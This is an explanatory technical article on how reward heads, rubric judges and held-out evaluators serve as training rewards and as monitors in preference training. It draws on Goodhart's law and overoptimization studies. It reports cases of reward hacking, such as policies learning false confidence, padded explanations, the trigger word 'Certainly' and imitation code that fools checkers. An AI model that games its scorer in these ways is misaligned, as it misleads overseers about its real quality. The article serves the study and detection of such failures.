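# Held-Out Attribute Evaluators and Optimized Reward Heads as Monitors of Preference Training

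## Attribute scores as rewards and as measurements

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward responses that people, or models standing in for people, judge to be better. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the classic three-step recipe, which OpenAI set with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good answers. They then collect comparisons between responses to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred response higher. Finally, they have the first model answer prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and update the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

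Many developers now score qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness separately instead of using a single score. They add these scores to form the reward, and they also plot each one over time to monitor training. Each score is then both a target and a measurement. These two uses can conflict because training selects for whatever the scorer rates highly, including responses it overrates.

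### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and a checkpoint is a copy of it saved at one point in training. At each step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and a scorer gives each response a number. An algorithm converts these numbers into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than expected. The update then makes the tokens (word pieces) in responses with positive advantages more probable and the tokens in those with negative advantages less probable. The updated policy generates the next batch of responses, so the scorer evaluates text from a model that keeps changing.

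Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates expected reward with an extra network, the value model, which predicts the reward still to come at each token. PPO also limits the size of each step by tracking the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio moves more than a small margin from 1 in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced, keeps the clipping but drops the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is its standing within the group:

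$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response receives this value. The update depends only on score differences within a group, so adding half a point to every response's score would raise the logged average by that amount without changing the update.

Both methods often come with a penalty for straying from the starting model, or reference model. Lambert writes the penalized reward as

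$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model. Practitioners call that term the KL distance. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows large when the policy favors text that the reference model would hardly ever write. The penalty is less universal than it was. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source tool, version 0.22.1 sets it to zero by default, and the tool logs the KL distance only when the penalty is on. A team that keeps the default therefore has no record of how far its policy has moved, unless it computes the figure separately.

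### Splitting a reward into attributes

An attribute score is a number for one quality of a response. A reward model can produce several of these scores if it has several outputs, each of which is called a reward head. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, ArmoRM, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The body of the network, called the backbone, converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the hidden state at the last token. Wang and colleagues kept the backbone frozen and trained a single linear layer to map the hidden state to 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained the layer on eight datasets of absolute ratings, so a response rated 2 out of 5 counts as a 2 rather than only as the loser of a comparison.

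A second network, the gate, combines the 19 ratings into one. It looks only at the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none negative, which sum to 1. A prompt that invites dangerous advice can thus give safety a large weight, and a mathematics problem can give it almost none. Before the weighting comes a correction. Most of the 19 ratings turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted from each a multiple of the verbosity rating, chosen so that the remaining correlation was zero on a reference dataset. If $r'$ is the list of corrected ratings and $g(x)$ the weights for prompt $x$, the final score is

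$$R = g(x)^\top r'$$

The resulting model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while a model more than forty times its size scored 89.3. The correction shows that scores from heads with sensible names also reflected something those names do not mention. The zero correlation holds on the reference dataset but may not hold on responses from a policy that training has changed. All 19 heads take the same hidden state as input, so their errors may not be independent.

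The other common way to split a reward is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which a judge grades a response. The judge is usually a language model, and the one whose verdicts form the reward is the training judge. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count it among the attractions of rubrics that people can read them and see where a score came from. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use, the judge gives each criterion $k$ a verdict $g_k$ of 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. Desirable properties have positive weights $w_k$, undesirable ones negative weights, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that came out well:

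$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric has desirable criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 and one pitfall with weight −2. A response that misses the most important criterion but satisfies the other two and avoids the pitfall earns (3 + 2 + 2)/12, or 0.58. A response that satisfies only the most important criterion and falls into the pitfall earns 5/12, or 0.42. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term compensation for cases where easy criteria make up for a critical one. This conflicts with how developers write rubrics. Lambert reprints a prompt for generating science rubrics in which an "essential" criterion is one whose omission invalidates the whole response, but under a weighted sum such an omission only lowers the score.

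*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gives a slightly different formula that subtracts the weight of any pitfall from the total and divides by the positive weights alone. With the same verdicts, the first response then earns 0.50 instead of 0.58. A third option, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation, is to give the judge the entire rubric and ask for one overall score, but then there are no verdicts on individual criteria to log.

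### The combined reward and the training log

However the attribute scores arise, developers usually add them up with fixed weights:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes this sum, taken before GRPO compares the responses, as a standard approach. Any attribute score in the sum counts as an optimized head, whether it comes from a literal head, a rubric judge or a short program that checks formatting.

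The weights are a poor guide to how strongly training optimizes each score. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier than the others, the policy often concentrates on it whatever the weights. The scores' ranges also matter. In one of their tasks, where a model learns to call software tools, the format score is 0 or 1 and the correctness score runs from −3 to 3, so correctness has six times the range even when the weights are equal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) makes a similar point about rubrics: a judge can correctly tell satisfied from unsatisfied criteria but separate them by a wider margin on some criteria, which then count for more. Summing the scores before normalizing also loses information. If two responses to a prompt have totals of 0 and 2, GRPO assigns them the same pair of advantages as if the totals were 0 and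 1. Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, normalizes each score within the group before adding them.

Logs of such runs usually have one curve per attribute. Hugging Face's tool records the mean and spread of each reward function at every step, along with the weighted total and the average response length. *SAW* (2026), which proposes changing the weights during training, plots a tool-calling model's format and correctness scores this way to find when each levels out. The plot is right for this purpose because it shows how quickly training raises each score. Readers of such curves often want to know instead whether the model's answers are becoming more correct.

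### Why a curve rises

A head labeled "correctness" could plausibly also reward a confident tone. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) identified a systematic bias in reward models toward high-confidence responses regardless of their quality, and the bias has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark, by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Those models give a single overall score, so applying this flaw to a correctness head is an assumption, though a modest one given the verbosity bias in ArmoRM's heads.

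Suppose the head scores an answer 0.7 for being correct plus 0.3 for being confident, and GRPO trains on this head alone. On one question, all four sampled answers are wrong, two of them hedged and two confident. The scores are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and the advantages are about −0.87 for the hedged answers and +0.87 for the confident ones. If all four answers were hedged and two were correct, the scores would be 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.7, but the advantages would be the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training therefore pushes the policy toward confidence on questions it cannot answer as strongly as it pushes it toward correctness on other questions.

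Over a run the figures, invented for illustration, might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Correct answers | Confident answers | Average score of the head | Score minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Middle | 66% | 70% | 0.67 | +0.01 |
| End | 60% | 100% | 0.72 | +0.12 |

The head's average is a proxy score, which is the score that training optimizes, treated as a stand-in for true quality. The share of correct answers serves as a gold score, which comes from the best available stand-in for the truth and is used only for evaluation. The last column is the proxy–gold gap, the proxy score minus the gold score on the same responses. The gap starts below zero only because the head scores on a different scale, so its growth is more informative than its level.

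The policy becomes more correct between the start and the middle, but that accounts for only about a third of the rise in the head's score. The rest comes from confidence. This is exploitation, which means raising an attribute score through the scorer's errors rather than through the attribute itself. From the middle to the end, the head's score keeps rising while correctness falls back, which is overoptimization. The head's curve alone doesn't show where one stage ends and the other begins. Mahmoud and colleagues likewise treat genuine improvement and exploitation as coexisting while a reward rises, so it makes little sense to ask whether a rising curve as a whole is real or fake.

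A curve can also rise when the policy has not changed. If correctness averages 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.4 on hard ones, a shift from an even mix to 70% easy prompts lifts the mean from 0.60 to 0.68. A new version of the training judge, or a switch between the two rubric formulas above, also moves the curve without any change in the policy. Scoring every checkpoint on one fixed set of prompts with an unchanged scorer prevents this. Mahmoud and colleagues do so every 25 training steps, with 300 test prompts per subject.

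Testing on fixed prompts outside the training data can also reverse a ranking based on training curves. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GDPO with a new way of combining rewards. In a test with four rewards, the new method scored higher on all of them when averaged over training, including a lead of 0.014 on accuracy. On a held-out set, its accuracy was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's. The comparison rests on two runs per method, and averaging over training favors a method that learns early, even if it ends no better.

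New prompts do not correct a flawed scorer, however. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where one metric gives different results on old and new data, from overoptimization, where the metric itself diverges from the goal. A reward head that favors confident answers will also favor them on new prompts, so detecting the flaw requires a different source of judgment.

Developers use four instruments to monitor preference training. The first is the optimized heads, whose scores training already computes. The second is a held-out evaluator, which scores an attribute but never contributes to the training reward, such as a second correctness model used only for monitoring. The third is a gold score, which usually comes from a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three frontier models from different companies, and warn that it is a stronger reference, not the truth. The fourth is a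 spot check, in which people read a small sample of the policy's responses during training. This is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent.

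## What optimization does to the score it maximizes

Training favors overrated responses as well as good ones, so when an optimized head's score rises, part of the rise is real improvement and part is error. A short calculation shows how large each part is and how much of the error a held-out evaluator reveals.

### Selecting on a score that contains errors

Let $A$ be the true level of an attribute in a response, such as its correctness. The optimized head gives the score $H = A + E_1$ and the held-out evaluator gives $V = A + E_2$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are their errors. Suppose that $A$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that $A$ is independent of the errors, and that the errors have correlation $r$. (In this section $A$ and $r$ no longer stand for the advantage and the reward.)

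For normal variables with mean zero, the expected value of one given another is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one, times the known value. The variance of $H$ is 2. Its covariance with $A$ is 1, and its covariance with $V$ is $1 + r$: 1 from the attribute that both scorers measure and $r$ from the errors they share. Therefore

$$E[A \mid H=h] = \frac{h}{2}, \qquad E[V \mid H=h] = \frac{(1+r)\,h}{2}$$

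Best-of-$n$ sampling is the simplest optimization this applies to. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the head scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. Since $H$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, the chosen response averages about 2.5 on the head when $n = 16$.

| Correlation of errors ($r$) | Optimized head $H$ | True attribute $A$ | Held-out evaluator $V$ | Share of the inflation that $V$ exposes |
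|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | All |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 | Half |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 | None |

The response is better than average by 1.25, but the head's score is above average by twice that amount. The factor of two comes from giving the attribute and the error equal variance. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the general result that the real share of the increase is the attribute's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If a head's error variance were a quarter of the attribute's, 80% of the increase in its score would be real.

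The last column follows from the two formulas. The head overstates the attribute by $h/2$, and the gap between the head and the held-out evaluator is $(1-r)h/2$, so comparing the two reveals a fraction $1 - r$ of the inflation. Keeping an evaluator's output out of the reward therefore helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the head's, and two scorers trained on the same data may well share errors.

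Scoring more responses does not solve this. With independent errors, $V$ varies by about 1.3 from one chosen response to the next, and averaging over 300 prompts reduces the uncertainty to about 0.07. The shared part, $rh/2$, stays in the average regardless of the number of prompts.

High accuracy on ordinary responses does not show that an evaluator's errors are independent of the reward head's. Before any selection, both scorers correlate with the true attribute at 0.71, whatever the correlation $r$ between their errors. They correlate with each other at $(1+r)/2$, which is 0.5 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Choosing a held-out evaluator by its agreement with the reward head therefore favors the worst monitor among equally accurate candidates, because the extra agreement consists of shared errors.

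The same result holds for a reward built from several heads. If two heads score unrelated attributes with independent errors, and best-of-16 selects on their sum, each head's score rises by 1.77 instead of 2.5 and each true attribute rises by 0.88, so half of each score's rise is still error. Spreading the optimization over more heads makes each score rise less, but the share of the rise that reflects the true attribute stays the same.

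### Goodhart's law and the fall in true quality

In this model, more selection always increases the true attribute. With the best of a million responses, the head's score would be about 6.9 and the attribute would be 3.4. But the head becomes worse at ranking the remaining candidates. Its correlation with the attribute is 0.71 across all responses and only 0.36 among the top sixteenth by score.

This is the mildest version of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, following a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The calculation above shows regressional Goodhart, in which the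 proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference between them. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old correlation no longer holds.

The other two kinds are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues illustrate the causal kind with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that manipulates the proxy, and Gao and colleagues considered the models they used in 2022 incapable of this.

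Regressional Goodhart alone cannot make true quality fall, at least with normal errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, prove that this holds even when the error correlates with true quality, provided true quality varies more than the error. They call this case benign because true quality keeps rising, although its correlation with the proxy among top-scored items shrinks to zero. For true quality to fall, errors must grow in unusual outputs.

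Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, can erase the gains from optimization. If a scorer occasionally makes an enormous mistake, the highest score is more likely to belong to an ordinary response with a huge error than to an extraordinary response. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when such errors are independent of quality, and quality rarely takes extreme values, selecting for ever higher scores returns quality to the level of unselected responses. Moderate selection improves quality, but further selection loses the gain. Quality can fall below the starting level only if the errors also depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worst items have the largest errors, and optimizing the score drives quality to its minimum.

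*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rule of thumb for scorers with heavy-tailed errors. The fraction of candidates selected should be no smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. A correlation of 0.99 therefore supports selecting the top 14% but no smaller fraction. Best-of-16 keeps about the top 6%, which requires a correlation of 0.998, far higher than any preference model achieves.

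It is less clear whether real reward models have such tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open models were roughly consistent with light tails. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, looked close to normally distributed on 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. A direct search for token sequences that Starling would overrate found only small gains, on text so improbable that a policy would have to move very far to produce it. But Kwa and colleagues observed only the tail of the scores, so they had to infer the tail of the errors, and they think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

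A rare output that the scorer overrates is enough to produce a fall without any heavy tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each and true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and quality 0.4, but it has a spurious feature that the reward model likes. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the starting policy's answers, reward and quality correlate at 0.88, which would pass most validation tests. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy makes each answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$. Working that out for weaker and weaker penalties gives:

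| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Probability of the overrated answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first the policy learns to give the better of the two common answers more often, and both columns on the right rise. Once that gain is used up, the policy can raise its reward only by giving the overrated answer more often. Quality then falls from 0.85 to 0.40 while reward rises by 0.02, so on a training plot the reward curve would appear to level off.

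Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this pattern to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of traffic in a simulator. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes under normal driving, but the optimized cars block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, while drivers on the ramps cannot complete their commutes.

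In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the optimized score correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but optimization broke the correlation and the true reward fell. In the language-model environment, where a larger reward model's score stood in for the true reward, unrestrained training lowered that score from 16.37 to 9.16. They did not train a policy on the larger model's score to establish an upper limit, because with enough optimization a policy exploited that model too.

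Laidlaw and colleagues set a stricter threshold for reward hacking than the one for overoptimization. In the invented run from the previous section, correctness rose and then fell back, but never below its starting level. They would not count that as reward hacking, so a team watching for reward hacking by their definition would have lost the entire gain without detecting a problem.

They also prove how much true improvement a proxy guarantees when nothing is known about its errors except its correlation $\rho$ with the truth under the base policy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under that policy,

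$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, which is related to the KL distance but grows much faster as the policy moves toward unusual text. The normal model above has $\rho = 0.71$. For best-of-4, $\chi^2$ is 1.29 and the proxy gain is 1.03, so the true gain is at least 0.32. For best-of-16, $\chi^2$ is 7.26 and the proxy gain is 1.77, so the lower bound on the true gain is −0.20. The attribute improved by 1.25 in that case under normal errors, but without an assumption about the errors, the same correlation and amount of selection do not rule out a small loss.

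Sometimes a score rises with almost no improvement in what it is meant to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with a proxy reward based on surface features such as citations, legal vocabulary and length. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero and so did the rolling correlation between the two. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03.

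### Measuring the peak

Before 2022, researchers had often seen quality fall under continued optimization but had rarely measured the decline, because each measurement would have required many human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the ground truth, or "gold" score. They used this model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

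They plotted the results against $d$, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling the KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ (a nat is the unit of KL distance when the logarithm is natural). For reinforcement learning with PPO they estimated it from the policy. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, two formulas fit the curves:

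$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both, $\alpha$ governs the initial gain and $\beta$ the loss that catches up with it. The two coefficients take different values for each method and each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-$n$,

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

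and for reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

One caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the value of $d$ at which the maximum occurs. The formulas also show where the gain falls back to zero. For best-of-$n$, this happens at twice the peak's value of $d$, or four times its KL distance. For reinforcement learning, it happens at $e$ times the peak's $d$, or about 7.4 times its KL distance, so the decline is more gradual relative to the peak's position. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails there.

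Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its prediction held when they checked it at $n = 60{,}000$. The proxy scores were harder to fit, but in both methods they kept growing roughly in proportion to $d$ and did not bend where the gold score peaked.

One prompt in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten candidates, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score went back up to 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

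Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to the regressional type of Goodhart's law. They attribute most of $\beta$, and hence the fall, to the extremal type. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which fits the idea that they make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar text. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

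A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance and the proxy–gold gap was nearly the same. This result may not generalize, since only two sizes were compared and both models were small and old by current standards. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. It stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending the run early would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

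### What the 2026 scaling laws change

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $K$ is the KL distance that the policy may travel and $M$ the number of comparisons behind the reward model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

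$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The $\sqrt{K}$ part agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured. The $\log M$ part comes from counting the responses in the data. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about any others. In the simplified model, where the true rewards of different responses are independent normal draws, a policy can therefore do no better than find the best of those $2M$ responses, whose expected reward grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, the data cannot guide further movement away from the starting policy, so the formula levels off. True reward falls, which the formula does not show, when the proxy continues to favor some responses over others where it has no data to support the ranking.

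To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, $\sqrt{M}$ 80%, and $M$ 57%. The difference between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. The researchers used best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 candidates, and also reweighted sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy, so the law still needs a test on an actual training run.

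If the theory holds, the KL distance at which further optimization starts to do harm depends on the reward model's data, so a safe limit from one run does not carry over to a run with a different reward model. More data raises the limit only slowly. Ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats to the distance the policy can usefully travel, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The theory indicates how the limit should shift between runs, but it does not fix the constants for a real dataset, so finding the limit itself still requires a gold score.

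Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite with language-model judges that compare two stories. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator more often than judges that answered immediately, at every size. But when the judges served as the reward, in seven of eight matched settings the judge that answered immediately trained the policy that the gold evaluator rated higher.

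With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy optimized against the reasoning judge reached a peak gold rating (an Elo score computed from wins and losses in paired comparisons) of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy optimized against an untrained reasoning judge was at 542, although that judge was much less accurate on the fixed dataset. The answer-only judge's policy peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the gap, and a follow-up with another gold evaluator was inconclusive. Even so, these results make accuracy on a fixed dataset a poor basis for choosing a reward, because the outcome depends on answers the policy has not yet written.

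### The direction of errors and their rate

The outcome of training may depend on the kind of error a checker makes rather than on its overall accuracy. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately adding errors to a program that could check every answer to a set of arithmetic problems. Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. A systematic false negative, in which the checker rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting mark, had the same effect. The policy learned to avoid the mark and kept improving.

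Systematic false positives did lasting damage to training. When the checker accepted any wrong answer close enough to the right one, it was soon accepting nearly all wrong answers, almost every response earned full reward, and learning stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy opened with that word, mostly reasoned correctly, and stopped improving too early. When the trigger word was "python", the policy began to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to near zero. The initial error rate did not predict which outcome would occur. In one comparison, a one-sided error pattern led to collapse, while a two-sided version with a higher error rate led only to a plateau.

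Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for a measurement that does predict the outcome. Their task has an exact true score for each explanation, whereas most experiments can check only the final answer. The policy receives an AI agent's request to use a tool, described by ten features such as the user's role and the target domain, and an access-control program's decision to allow or block it. The policy must explain which features caused the decision. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can check them all and list every minimal set of features sufficient for a decision.

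The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to a minimal set, with recall, the share of that set that the explanation covers. If three features caused a decision and an explanation cites those three and five others, its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8, and its true score is 0.55 before any penalties. Arunkumar and colleagues built seven degraded verifiers, each with a realistic flaw. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps and also scored every response with the exact verifier.

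They measured each verifier's selection error and signed gap before training. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The signed gap is the verifier's score minus the true score, averaged over test explanations. Verifiers with a positive gap are optimistic, and those with a negative gap are pessimistic. The table gives one run per verifier. The policy's true score started at 0.73.

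| Verifier used as reward | Direction | Selection error | Its own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features fix the decision? | Optimistic | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recall only | Optimistic | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Outcome only: is the decision word right? | Optimistic | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Coarse categories | Optimistic | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
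| Random misreading of 15% of features | Pessimistic | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Random misreading of 30% of features | Pessimistic | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Outdated rules | Pessimistic | 0.02–0.04 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Language-model judge | Pessimistic | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

(The verifiers' own scores come from small tests during training and the true scores from 96 held-out cases, so the two columns are not directly comparable to the second decimal.)

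The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers do not penalize naming extra features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. Under the sufficiency verifier, the number of features it cited rose from about six to seven or eight. Under the outcome-only verifier, every response soon had the right decision word, so all scores within a group were equal and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The outdated rules badly understated quality but did no harm, because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. The size of a proxy–gold gap is therefore a weak guide to how much harm optimizing the proxy does.

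Arunkumar and colleagues modeled the loss in true score, relative to training on the exact reward, as a coefficient times selection error times the share of steps that produced an update. The coefficient was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the same amount of misranking reaching the policy caused 2.3 times as much loss when the verifier was optimistic. Optimistic misranking rewards a specific bad behavior that the policy can learn, whereas pessimistic noise mostly wastes training signal.

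Despite that ratio, the noisy pessimistic verifiers reduced quality about as much in total as the optimistic ones, because they misranked more or because none of their steps went without an update. The coarse categories were optimistic but nearly harmless, since they misranked so little. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on grade-school mathematics in which random false negatives hurt more than random false positives. The direction of the errors therefore multiplies the effect of misranking, most of all when the errors follow a pattern the policy can learn, but knowing the direction does not replace measuring how much misranking there is.

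The direction of a verifier's errors matters more for monitoring, because optimistic errors hide real problems while pessimistic ones only cause false alarms. The optimistic verifiers that did harm all gave perfect scores while true quality fell below its starting point. With random misreadings at 15% and 30%, true quality also fell, but the verifier's score was even lower than true quality, so a team looking at the log would have known something was wrong.

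Arunkumar and colleagues found less damage when they repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several training configurations. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, clearly above noise in seven, but the damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage per unit of misranking, by a factor of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The ordering, unlike the coefficients, looks dependable for one narrow task and models of about 4 billion parameters.

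The model also padded its explanations on real access-control policies that it had not seen in training. These explanations had a recall of 0.97, but their precision of 0.70 tied for the lowest of any version of the model. Their combined score was still the highest, although the differences in that score were within the noise. An evaluator that logged only the combined score would have ranked the exploiting model first, whereas separate scores for precision and recall would have revealed the padding.

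Testing a verifier before training is still worthwhile because selection error did predict which verifiers would do harm. However, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it works once a policy trains against it.

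## What the optimized heads still show

An optimized head's score is still a useful measurement, but mostly when it falls or stalls well below its maximum. Training pushes the score up whether or not the attribute improves, so a rise is weak evidence of improvement. A fall or stall means that something is counteracting that pressure.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a head's score rises in 95% of the runs that improve its attribute and in 85% of the runs that do not. If the probability of real improvement starts at 50%, a rise increases it only to 53%, but a failure to rise lowers it to 25%. This asymmetry depends on how easily a policy can exploit the head. If the score rose in only 5% of the runs without real improvement, a rise would increase the probability to 95%. A program that checks for an exact format comes close to this, but a learned head for helpfulness does not.

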